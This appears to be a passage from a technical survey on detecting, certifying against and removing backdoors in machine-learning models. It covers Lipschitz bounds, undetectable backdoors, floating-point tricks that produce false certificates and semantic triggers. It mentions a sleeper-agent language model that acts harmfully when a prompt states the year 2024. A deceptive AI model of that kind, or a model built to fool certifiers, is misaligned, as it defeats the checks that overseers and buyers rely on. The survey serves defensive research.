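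Both findings can be true of the same model. The yellow patch on a mid-grey background has an l2 size of 2.60, so the straight line from the clean image to the triggered one is 2.60 long. If the correct class leads the attacker's class by 5 points at the start of the line and trails it by 5 at the end, the lead falls by 10, and the slope must reach at least 3.8 somewhere. If the whole fall happens within a stretch of length 0.4 around the middle, the slope averages 25 there and is zero on the rest of the line.

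At the triggered image, noise of scale 0.1 would have to move a copy 13 standard deviations back along the line to restore the correct class, so all the copies agree and W is 0. At the midpoint, the copies split evenly and W is 0.69. A Lipschitz constant covers every input, including those in the steep stretch, while W at the triggered image reflects only the flat region beyond that stretch.

The same flat region is why a triggered image can have a large certified radius under run-time noise. An exact-match trigger has no such region. A test based on W could therefore help against some of the triggers that still work under run-time noise, but it would miss many that the noise disables.

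A low W does not prove that anyone planted a trigger. Grosse and colleagues also searched for small patterns that send every image to one class. They found such patterns even in clean models, and the test flagged all of them. They did not study attackers who try to avoid the test.

### Does adversarial training help or hurt?

Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive around its training examples. Each training step searches for the small change to each example that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the changed version. One might expect this to make a trigger planted in the training data harder to learn.

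Weng, Lee and Wu found the reverse in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020). They added a small patch to some training images of one class and left the labels correct. The last two rows of the table show results for interval bound propagation instead of adversarial training. This method certifies the model against small changes to every entry of the input.

| Data and robust training method | Poisoned share of training images | Trigger success, ordinary training | Trigger success, robust training |
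|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial | 5% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 5% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 5% | 3.9% | 65.4% |
| MNIST, certified | 5% | 36.3% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, certified | 0.5% | 81.8% | 100% |

The certificates were correct, but they apply only to changes within a per-entry limit, and a patch can exceed that limit in the few entries it covers. Penalizing the Lipschitz constant without adversarial training reduced trigger success to 5.7% on MNIST but raised it to 75.6% on CIFAR-10.

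Weng and colleagues explain that adversarial training discourages a model from relying on faint patterns, so it relies more on conspicuous ones, such as a patch that always appears with the same label. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) of the paper recommended claiming only that robust models more readily pick up triggers consistent with the class label, rather than claiming a general trade-off. The effect also made one kind of repair easier. A method that reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it reduced the success rate of a complex watermark on ImageNet to 4.0% after adversarial training, compared with 39.8% after ordinary training. However, the ordinary model had learned the trigger from falsely labelled images.

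Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, replied that the result depends on which changes the training uses. Against a 3×3 patch on CIFAR-10, training with changes of up to 12/255 per entry left trigger success at 100%. At 16/255, trigger success fell to nearly zero, but accuracy fell to about 70%. Spatial training, which shifts pixels instead of changing their brightness, did much better, probably because it distorts the patch. For comparison, the table includes random changes that reduce accuracy by about as much.

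| Trigger | Changes used in training | Accuracy | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | none | 94.8% | 100% |
| Patch | worst-case shifts | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Patch | random shifts | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Overlay | none | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Overlay | worst-case, up to 4/255 per entry | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Overlay | random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |

Spatial training did not stop the overlay. Training on both kinds of worst-case change together reduced the triggers' average success rate on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 2.4%, but accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. The journal version, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), reports that spatial training no longer stopped the patch when an attacker had added it, with false labels, to 10% of the training images.

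Later results are also mixed. In *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), adversarial training reduced trigger success from 100% to at most 5%, but the newer backdoor in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* survived it. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises experiments as showing that robustness to certain adversarial attacks may increase vulnerability to backdoors. Gao and colleagues' results indicate that adversarial training helps when its changes to the training inputs disrupt the trigger and can hurt when they leave it intact. A vendor's statement that a model is "adversarially trained" is therefore no reason to expect fewer backdoors.

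### Suspicion and repair

A certificate covers every change within its limit, including triggers that nobody has thought of. A sensitivity measurement is a diagnostic based on comparing a model's value with those of models in which researchers planted backdoors, and a new kind of backdoor may not follow the same pattern.

Even for familiar backdoors, an alarm is a reason to suspect a model, not proof that it has a backdoor. Xu and colleagues' method raised no false alarms on 60 clean models, but a method with a false-alarm rate of almost 5% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. Suppose a company screens 1,000 models, of which ten have backdoors. A method with that false-alarm rate might find nine or ten of them, but it would also flag nearly 50 clean models, so only about one alarm in six would be correct.

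A successful repair does not certify the network either. Removing a channel cannot raise a layer's spectral norm, so pruning never makes the product bound worse, but the improvement is usually far too small to give a useful certificate. Suppose a plain network has 18 layers and pruning lowers each layer's norm from 3 to 2.5. The product falls from 387 million to 15 million, and a margin of 10 then gives a certified radius of about 0.0000005.

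Low trigger success after a repair also does not show that the backdoor is gone, because *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) shows that an attacker can control how often a trigger succeeds in tests. Still, a buyer who has to use a suspect model has good reason to repair it, since the repair takes few resources and often works. The buyer can then add run-time noise or masks to the repaired model, because the guarantees of these defences hold for any base model.

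## Checking that the constraint really holds

A certified radius is only as reliable as the Lipschitz constant used to compute it. If a vendor states a constant of 1 and the true constant is 3, every radius is three times too large. A constant can support a certificate if it comes from the network's design or a calculation on the weights, but not if it is estimated from sampled inputs.

A built-in bound is the easiest to check. If a vendor claims that a layer is orthogonal, the buyer can multiply its weight matrix by its transpose and see how far the result is from the identity matrix. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Lipschitz certification takes milliseconds per input and has scaled to models with billions of parameters. If a network has no built-in bound, the buyer has to calculate one.

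### Why the exact constant is out of reach

Each hidden unit of a ReLU network either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a single matrix, and its spectral norm is easy to calculate. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest such norm over all the on/off patterns that inputs can produce. There are up to about a million patterns with 20 hidden units, and up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ with 300.

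Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that computing the exact l2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. An efficient method that worked for every such network would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that, under a standard conjecture, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor close to the number of inputs for the l1 and l-infinity norms. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the two-layer result to all lp norms and reports that approximation within any fixed factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks.

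These results concern the worst case, and many real networks may be easier to check, but a dishonest trainer can choose which network to deliver. The exact methods that *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) surveys take exponential time. The same paper notes that the Lipschitz constant can be computed efficiently within a small enough distance of one input, but this local constant covers only triggers that move the input no further than that distance.

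### Upper bounds from the weights

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can be valid even if it is far above the true value. The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which can be far too high because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip method lowers the bound by treating each pair of neighbouring layers together, using the on/off pattern of the units between them that stretches inputs most. In the best case, this divides the bound by about π for every activation layer, or by about 100 in total for a network with five linear layers and four activation layers.

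The table compares both bounds with the steepest slopes that Scaman and Virmaux found in the same networks.

| Network | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope at the data points | Steepest slope found by a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 4 layers | 33 | 21 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 2 inputs, 10 layers | 19,248 | 2,463 | 10.0 | 17.1 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 174 | 86 | 12.6 | 25.5 |
| MNIST, 10 layers | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 38.3 | 107.8 |

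With only two inputs, a fine grid covers the whole input space, so the last column is close to the true constant. For ten layers, the product bound is over 1,000 times too high and SeqLip is still over 100 times too high. For AlexNet, an early image network, SeqLip lowers the bound from 36 million to about 5 million. A margin of 10 would then give a certified radius of about 0.000001. On large networks, SeqLip uses an approximate search for the worst pattern, so its result may be slightly too low to be a valid upper bound.

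*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which gives much tighter bounds. LipSDP uses the fact that the slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by u, its output changes by an amount a between 0 and u, so a·(u − a) ≥ 0.

The absolute value |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows how this helps. When x changes by u, let the outputs of the two units change by a and b. The input to the second unit changes by −u, so b·(−u − b) ≥ 0. We can add twice each of these non-negative quantities to the squared change in the output:

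(a + b)² ≤ (a + b)² + 2a(u − a) + 2b(−u − b) = u² − (u − a + b)² ≤ u².

The output therefore never changes by more than the input does, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The true constant is exactly 1, whereas the product bound for the same network is 2.

For a larger network, a computer searches for the multipliers (2 and 2 in this example) that give the smallest bound. The search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices that computers can solve efficiently at moderate size. Anyone given the multipliers can confirm the bound by checking one matrix inequality, without repeating the search.

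On networks trained for MNIST, LipSDP's bounds almost matched the true constants. But the matrix grows with the depth of the network, and *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes the time and memory this requires as a serious limitation for deep networks. Newer methods use the fact that any valid multipliers give a valid bound, even if they are not the best ones. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) computes the multipliers from formulas instead of searching for them numerically. ECLipsE gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's, and EP-LipSDP restates the problem in terms of eigenvalues without loosening the bound.

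Calculating the Lipschitz constant more tightly cannot make a steep network safe. If the true constant is 1,000, even an exact calculation gives a certified radius of only 0.007 for a margin of 10.

### A sampled estimate is only a lower bound

A tester can calculate the slope at many inputs, or the ratio of output change to input change for many pairs of inputs, and report the largest value found. That value is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio over all pairs.

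The shortfall can be large even when nobody is hiding anything. In the two-input network with ten layers, Scaman and Virmaux got a steepest slope of 5.8 from a randomised search and 17.1 from the grid. Anyone who used 5.8 as the constant would certify radii about three times too large. A grid is not possible with thousands of inputs, so the tester cannot find out how far the search fell short.

Samples can disprove a claim, however. If a vendor states a Lipschitz constant of 1, and two inputs 0.1 apart give outputs 0.3 apart, the claim is false.

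### Why queries cannot find a smooth trigger

A buyer who can only query the model might hope that smoothness makes hidden behaviour easier to find. Suppose a clean model f and a backdoored model g both have Lipschitz constant L, and their scores differ by G at some triggered input. If we move a distance r away from that input, each score changes by at most L·r, so the difference is still at least G − 2L·r. Within a radius of

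r = G / (4L)

the models therefore differ by at least G/2. A tester doesn't have to hit the trigger exactly, only to land somewhere in this ball.

With L = 1 and G = 1, the radius is 0.25. If the model has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, the ball can fill about 20% of the input space, and a few random queries will probably find it. With 20 inputs, the ball fills at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the space, and with the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image, it fills at most 10⁻⁵³¹⁵.

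A clever tester need not query at random, but a classical result shows that no strategy is good enough in the worst case. Suppose a function on n inputs between 0 and 1 has constant L in the l-infinity norm, and the tester wants a value within e of the function's lowest. Nesterov (2012), in *Lecture 1*, proves that this can take at least (L/2e)ⁿ queries. For L/2e = 2, the argument is as follows:

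1. Cut the range of every input in half, which divides the input space into 2ⁿ small cubes.
2. Answer 0 to every query.
3. If the tester makes fewer than 2ⁿ queries, at least one cube contains no query.
4. The function may have a dip of depth L/4 at the centre of that cube and return to 0 at its edges. This respects the constant L and fits every answer given, so the tester cannot know whether the dip exists.

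For n = 20 this takes 2²⁰ queries, or about a million, which is feasible. For n = 3,072 it takes about 6 × 10⁹²⁴. The dip extends across half the range of every input, but it is hard to find because a query has to fall in the correct half for all 3,072 inputs at once. The result also holds for networks with Lipschitz constant L in l2, because any function that meets the l-infinity limit also meets the l2 limit.

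Better queries do not help the tester. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) derives an exponential bound that holds even if each query also returns the function's derivatives, and notes that a plain grid attains it. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) covers strategies that choose their queries at random. Monotonicity does not help either, as the example of the detector with one secret set among 10²⁹ showed.

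A vendor's actual model is not an arbitrary smooth function, and some triggers are easy to find. But the lower bounds mean that a search that finds none proves very little.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

The query bound covers the worst possible function, which might be far too complicated for a real network to compute. Goldwasser and colleagues show that efficient networks can contain hidden triggers too, and they define two levels of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if nobody who only queries the model can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and clean models differ. It is white-box undetectable if even someone with all the weights cannot efficiently tell whether the model has a backdoor.

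Their black-box construction works with any model and relies on digital signatures, codes that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Making a triggered input also requires the key, so someone who has seen many of them still cannot make a new one. An inspector with the weights may notice the added mechanism but cannot find an input that activates it.

Their white-box constructions, in which the trainer tampers only with the random numbers, cover a much narrower class of models. In these models, training draws the first layer at random and fits only the last. Anyone who sees one triggered input can work out how to trigger all the others. It is an open question whether similar backdoors exist for ordinary deep networks, whose training adjusts every layer.

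The triggers can be small. In the random-feature construction, their l2 size grows as d^ε, where d is the number of inputs and ε can be any positive number. For adversarial examples that arise naturally, the size grows as about √d. With 3,072 inputs, d^0.1 is about 2.2 and √d is about 55. These formulas leave out constant factors, so they give only rough sizes.

Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient training.

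"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concludes that undetectable backdoors are "a significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying robustness. If a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers but allows an undetectable backdoor, there is another classifier whose answer to any input can be flipped by a small change to that input, and no efficient algorithm can tell the two classifiers apart. An efficient test therefore can't reliably certify the robust classifier without also certifying the backdoored one.

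### Why a certificate is still possible

The answer depends on whether the robustness comes with a proof that a buyer can check:

1. Suppose an efficient checker reads the weights and certifies an input only if no change of size r or less can alter the answer.
2. Suppose that honestly trained models usually pass this check at a particular input.
3. A model with a working trigger of size r or less at that input cannot pass, since the certificate would be false.
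4. The checker therefore tells the two models apart, and the backdoor is not white-box undetectable.

If a white-box undetectable backdoor exists, honestly trained models must almost always fail the check too. The roadblock therefore applies to training methods whose models may be robust but come with no efficiently checkable proof of it. It does not apply within the certified radius of a network with orthogonal layers, because the matrices and the margin are the proof.

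A robustness certificate needs to cover the whole model. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their random-feature result holds even if the trainer fits the last layer with a method that makes linear models certifiably robust. Such a certificate covers only limited changes to the features that enter the last layer, and a trigger that changes the input slightly can exceed that limit by changing all of these features at once.

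A failed check is also weak evidence of a backdoor unless the bank asked for a certifiable network, because nearly all ordinary networks fail.

### Correcting the model instead of testing it

When testing is hopeless, the buyer can try to enforce the property. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) examines whether one can remove backdoors without looking for them, starting from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 45, the user draws a random number, say 80, and asks the program for 37 + 80 and 45 − 80. The results are 17 and 65, which add up to 82. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The program never receives the original question, so a secret rule triggered by that question has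 no effect.

This works because addition obeys exact rules, which photographs and loan applications do not. A local filter needs much less. It stands between the user and an untrusted function f, and answers each query x with a corrected value F(x) after looking up f at some inputs of its own choice. It makes two promises:

- F obeys the limit, Lipschitz or monotone, whatever f is.
- If f already obeys the limit, F(x) is very probably equal to f(x), or within a small error of it.

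*Testing and Reconstruction of Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data Privacy* (Jha and Raskhodnikova) began the study of Lipschitz filters. In its application, an analyst submits a program to run on confidential records, and the data holder adds enough noise to the result to hide any one person's data. The noise needed depends on the program's Lipschitz constant, which the analyst might misstate, deliberately or by mistake. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (Lange, Linder and colleagues, 2023) mentions privacy software that underestimated the constants of functions as simple as sums.

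One formula for a Lipschitz filter is

F(x) = the smallest value of f(y) + L · ‖x − y‖ over all inputs y.

Suppose the limit L is 0.25 per £1,000, and the loan model scores a customer at 0.1 for every amount except £10,000.37, where the score jumps to 1. At that amount, the filter takes the score one penny away, 0.1, and adds the 0.0000025 that L allows for a penny. This removes the secret rule, and the filter would not change a model that already obeyed the limit. But the filter has to check every possible input, and with 100 yes-or-no features there are about 10³⁰ of them.

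Cleverer filters cannot, in general, avoid making exponentially many lookups. In *Limitations of Local Filters of Lipschitz and Monotone Functions* (2014), a journal version of work from 2012, Awasthi, Jha and colleagues consider functions of d yes-or-no inputs. They prove that, for large d, every Lipschitz filter and every monotone filter sometimes needs at least 2^(0.009·d) lookups to answer a single query. That is about 200 million lookups for 3,072 inputs and about 10²⁷ for a malware detector with 10,000 features. The Lipschitz result holds even if the filter may be wrong by up to d/402.

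Keeping the filter's answers consistent is difficult because it handles each query separately. If f breaks the limit only between inputs x and y, the filter has to change its answer at one of them. It must therefore detect the conflict while answering the query for x or y, and either input could conflict with a vast number of others.

Lange and colleagues avoided the bound for Lipschitz filters in the case where the scores have a limited range. Let r be the range divided by the largest change that one step in one input may cause. Their filter needs about d^O(r) lookups, where O(r) stands for a constant multiple of r, and they prove that an exponent of roughly this kind is unavoidable. The corrected function differs from f on at most twice as many inputs as the closest Lipschitz function does.

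A larger r also means stronger protection. If scores run from 0 to 1 and one feature can change them by at most 0.25, r is 4 and the filter needs comparatively few lookups. But a trigger that changes four features can still move the score across its whole range. Excluding triggers of 50 features requires r to be above 50, which takes an impossibly large number of lookups.

Limiting the range of scores does not help monotone filters, because the exponential bound of Awasthi and colleagues already holds for scores between 0 and 1. A buyer who wants a monotone model should therefore have monotonicity built in.

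Randomized smoothing also corrects an untrusted model as it runs, and the number of times it must run the model does not grow with the number of inputs, d. The lower bounds do not apply to it because it does not guarantee that a well-behaved model stays nearly unchanged. The accuracy part of Goldwasser and colleagues' smoothing theorem allows an error that grows with √d.

### When rounding breaks the proof

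All the proofs so far use exact real numbers, but computers round. The common single-precision format keeps about seven significant decimal digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, which equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of operations also matters, since subtracting the large numbers first gives 1 in both formats.

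Strictly speaking, a network that rounds has no finite Lipschitz constant. If a program rounds its input to the nearest whole number, inputs of 0.4999 and 0.5001 give outputs of 0 and 1. The change in output is 5,000 times the change in input, and the ratio is even larger for inputs closer together on either side of 0.5. Real rounding steps are much smaller, but they do not shrink as the inputs move closer together.

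*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed early on that rounding can invalidate the results of verification programs. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) then found false certificates systematically, with success rates of up to 23% for a linear classifier on MNIST and up to 15% for a neural network.

Certificates for Lipschitz networks are very cautious, but rounding error can still undermine them. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, estimate the rounding error in each layer at about 10⁻⁸ and expect a small Lipschitz constant to stop it from growing much. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* shows that this is reasonable for ordinary networks but wrong for networks built to deceive the certifier. In that paper, Toby Murray tested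 a certifier that uses exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of correctness.

For normally trained networks in single precision, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. With half-precision numbers, which many systems use to save memory, he found them at radii up to 0.009. At the radii the networks were designed for, he found no false certificates for any test image.

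He then altered the weights so that rounding errors became about a million times larger, while the Lipschitz constants stayed the same. The MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. The table shows how many certificates an attack proved false. The true numbers may be higher, because the attack can miss some.

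| Altered network | Certified radius | Certificates proved false | Share of all certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot repair this, so Murray adds a separate allowance for rounding. In the notation used earlier, an input is certified at radius r only if

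margin > √2 · L · r + D,

where D is the most that rounding can change the gap between the scores, at the original input and anywhere within r of it. With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, a D of 0.00001 leaves the radius at 0.354. If a trainer has inflated D to 0.4, the radius falls to 0.07.

The calculation of L needs the same care. Murray uses Gram iteration and tracks the rounding errors in that iteration. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that the attack had proved false. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. A proof assistant has checked the theory but not the Python program that implements it. The theory covers only plain layered networks with simple activations such as ReLU.

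The proof for run-time noise assumes that noisy copies of two nearby inputs are hard to tell apart, but rounding can leave traces of the original input in the last digits. Voráček and Hein built a base model whose smoothed version had a certified radius of 1.26 around one input, although an input 0.8 away got a different answer. They also prove that a classifier can have 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images (sorted into two classes), even though a change of size 1 or less alters the answer for every image. They warn that a company could use such a model to pass a regulator's test on a known set of images.

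Voráček and Hein's repair changes how the program draws and adds the noise. It takes almost no extra time for inputs whose values come in fixed steps, such as ordinary image files. The certificates of the ordinary classifiers they tested hardly changed, so they recommend always using the repaired procedure for such inputs. A buyer who smooths an untrusted model has particular reason to do so, because a model designed to exploit rounding would look normal under the usual procedure.

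The hardware can also act as the trigger. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but differently on machines that use a certain precision or order of operations. None of the verification programs they tested detected this. Graphics processors often change the order of additions from one run to the next, so a proof has to allow for rounding errors in every order the machine might use. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the decimal point, is a possible alternative because its rounding errors are easier to bound.

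The bank therefore has to certify the model as it will run, in the same number format and on hardware whose rounding the proof covers. If it later converts the weights from single to half precision to save memory, it has to recompute the certificates.

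## Triggers defined by meaning

A certificate covers only changes up to a set size, even if it allows for every rounding error, and some triggers have no fixed size. A semantic trigger is defined by the meaning of an input's content, such as an object in a photograph, the topic of a text or a stated date. The same meaning can take many forms, and the attacker can choose any of them.

Chen, Liu and colleagues used glasses as one of the triggers in the face-recognition attack that needed about 50 poisoned examples. Glasses look different on every face and in every light, so no single pattern of pixels describes them. Suppose they cover 5% of a 224×224 colour image and change each colour value there by 0.3. The change then has an l2 norm of about 26, while the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results was 3.

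CrowdStrike's phrase about Tibet is an example in text. If the model responds to the topic rather than the exact words, a prompt that mentions Lhasa may have the same effect. A date can also act as a trigger. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a "sleeper agent" built by Hubinger and colleagues, a language model that behaves harmfully when the prompt indicates that the year is 2024. Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training could strengthen this backdoor. Changing "2023" to "2024" alters one character, but a writer can also convey the year through a paragraph of recent news.

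### Why a stricter bound removes the task too

A useful model has to respond to objects, topics and dates. For example, the age of a person born in 1990 depends on the current year, so a bound strict enough to stop a change of year from affecting the output would also stop the model from answering correctly. The G/D ceiling applies here too, and in text D can be as small as one word. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat". If a certificate covers every one-word change to the first sentence, a sentiment classifier must wrongly give the second sentence the same label.

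When training pushes the bound too low, a network can become robust because its answer hardly depends on the text. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained small networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With ordinary training, a network classified 89.0% of the reviews correctly, but none of its answers was certified against even one changed character. With a strong penalty on the Lipschitz constant, accuracy fell to 56.2%, and 55.7% of the reviews had an answer that was both correct and certified. A classifier that gives every review the same answer would also score 55.7%.

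The main way around this problem is to keep the bound but measure distance differently, so that the trigger is a small change and the differences that matter to the task are large.

### Brightness, rotation and other image transformations

*TSS* (2020) changes the distance for images by randomising a transformation instead of the individual pixels. For brightness, the simplest case, the program makes each noisy copy of the image by drawing one random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation s and adding it to every entry. A vote over the predictions for these copies then decides the label as usual.

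If an attacker has already brightened the image by b, the total change in each copy is b plus the random number, so the attack only moves the centre of a one-dimensional bell curve from 0 to b. Cohen and colleagues' formula then applies to b alone, and for two classes it gives a radius of s·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With s = 0.1 and 99% agreement, the answer stays the same for any uniform change in brightness of up to 0.23. On a 32×32 colour image, such a change has an l2 size of up to 12.9, more than twice that of the largest patch in the earlier table. The calculation assumes that the program does not clip values to the range from 0 to 1.

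Rotation is harder, because rotating an image by 10° and then by 5° does not give exactly the same pixels as rotating it by 15°. Each rotation blends neighbouring pixels and loses some of the corners. *TSS* needs a different method for transformations that do not combine exactly. One way is to check a fine grid of angles, calculate the most the image can change in l2 distance between neighbouring angles, and require the certified l2 radius at every angle on the grid to exceed that distance.

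Like other smoothing certificates, these hold for any base model. They can rule out a trigger that is a tint or a tilt if the defender anticipated that transformation. Changing the brightness or rotating the image does not add glasses to a face, so a certificate for those transformations does not cover glasses. A defender could use an image generator to draw glasses of many shapes and treat the generator's settings as the transformation's parameters. The certificate would then cover the glasses that this generator can draw, but not a hat or a scarf.

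### Deleting words at random

The natural distance for text is the edit (or Levenshtein) distance, the fewest words or characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Huang and colleagues certify robustness within this distance using deletion-only randomized smoothing. They make each noisy copy of the text by deleting each word independently with probability p, then take a vote over the classifier's predictions on the copies, as usual.

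Suppose an attacker has replaced r words, and a share μ of the copies vote for the top class. In a share p^r of the copies, all r words have disappeared, and what remains is the same as if the attacker had done nothing. The other copies make up 1 − p^r, so even if they all voted for the top class, at least μ − (1 − p^r) of its votes came from copies without the altered words. The original text would produce those votes too. The answer is therefore safe as long as

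μ − 1 + p^r ≥ 1/2.

Huang and colleagues prove the same limit for any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.99, the limit covers six edits. The proof requires no knowledge of the base model, so the buyer only needs to query it. In their tests on Windows malware, which treated programs as sequences of bytes, the smoothed detector had a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 edited bytes.

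The limit is more generous if the attacker can only insert words. The original text is then the received text with r words removed, and a share p^r of the received text's copies look exactly like copies of the original. If a share q of the original's copies vote against the top class, at least p^r·q of the received text's copies do so as well. Therefore

q ≤ (1 − μ) / p^r.

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.99, q stays below one half for up to 37 inserted words.

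### A letter about bees

Suppose the bank uses a purchased classifier to sort customers' letters into "approve" and "refer to staff". The vendor has added a secret rule that approves any letter about beekeeping. A customer whose letter should go to staff adds the words "I also keep bees". The letter now has about 200 words, and the bank smooths the classifier by deleting 90% of its words at random.

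If the rule depends on the word "bees", it takes effect in only one copy in ten. If the other copies all vote to refer the letter, the vote is 90% to 10%. The formula for arbitrary edits then covers four changed words, which is the length of the added sentence. The formula for insertions covers 15. The bank can be confident that the added sentence did not change the answer.

Now suppose the customer rewrites the letter around a plan to sell honey. The new version replaces 60 of the 200 words with others about hives, swarms and nectar, but never mentions bees by name. Each copy keeps six of these words on average, and only 0.2% of copies lose all of them. If any one of these words is enough for the rule to detect the topic, nearly every copy produces a vote to approve. The bank's formula then certifies the approval against six edits, although the original letter is 60 edits away.

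To cover 60 edits, the bank would have to delete at least 98.9% of the words in each copy, even if every copy were sorted the same way. That would leave about two words of the letter in each copy, too few for anyone to sort it.

### Newer certificates for text

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones and still make sense. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with the length of the text, so that about the same number of words remains. If 20 words are enough to classify a text, a 200-word letter can lose 90% of its words and a 1,000-word report can lose 98%. The largest possible certificate for replaced words then grows from six words for the letter to 34 for the report. The proof is more complicated than for a fixed rate because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate.

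*AdaptDel* tests the method on RoBERTa, an older and fairly small language model, using reviews, spam and unreliable news. The method increased the average certified radius by more than 50% compared with a fixed rate, with little or no loss of accuracy. The paper reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That number overstates the gain. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 200 tokens, one more edit multiplies the count by several million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five more edits. Huang and colleagues themselves call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

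Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant with respect to character edits, which avoids the need for random copies. Their classifier, LipsLev, represents each character as a list of numbers, passes these lists through a convolution, and adds up the results over the whole text. One edit can change the lists only by a limited amount, and the weights limit how much the convolution and the last layer can amplify that change. The product of these limits bounds the effect of one edit on the gap between two classes' scores. LipsLev rescales its layers so that this bound is at most 1. If the top class leads every other by 2.7, two edits cannot change the answer. Calculating this guarantee takes only one run of the network.

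The table gives percentages of test texts. An exhaustive check tries every possible single edit, so it shows how much of the true robustness the Lipschitz bound misses.

| Texts | Correct | Withstand every single edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| Short film reviews | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| Long film reviews | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
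| Fake news (50 texts) | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |

Adding "Tibet" and a space takes six character edits, so these certificates are too small for most trigger words. They also apply only to simple convolutional networks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list several obstacles to extending them to transformers, including that attention is hard to bound and that changing a single character can alter how the tokenizer splits text into words and parts of words.

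### Searching for the trigger before adding noise

He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, aim directly at backdoors. They consider a user who downloads a language model with a planted trigger and trains it further on clean examples of a classification task. Their defence works as follows:

1. During the further training, limit the size of the weights and add a little Gaussian noise to those in the top ten layers.
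2. After training, make 20 copies of the model and add fresh noise to the same layers of each.
3. For each input, search for the passages where small edits change the model's output most. He and colleagues borrow this idea from fuzzing, which tests software with many altered inputs.
4. Randomly insert, delete, replace or swap words, mostly in the suspicious passages.
5. Let the 20 models vote on the altered texts.

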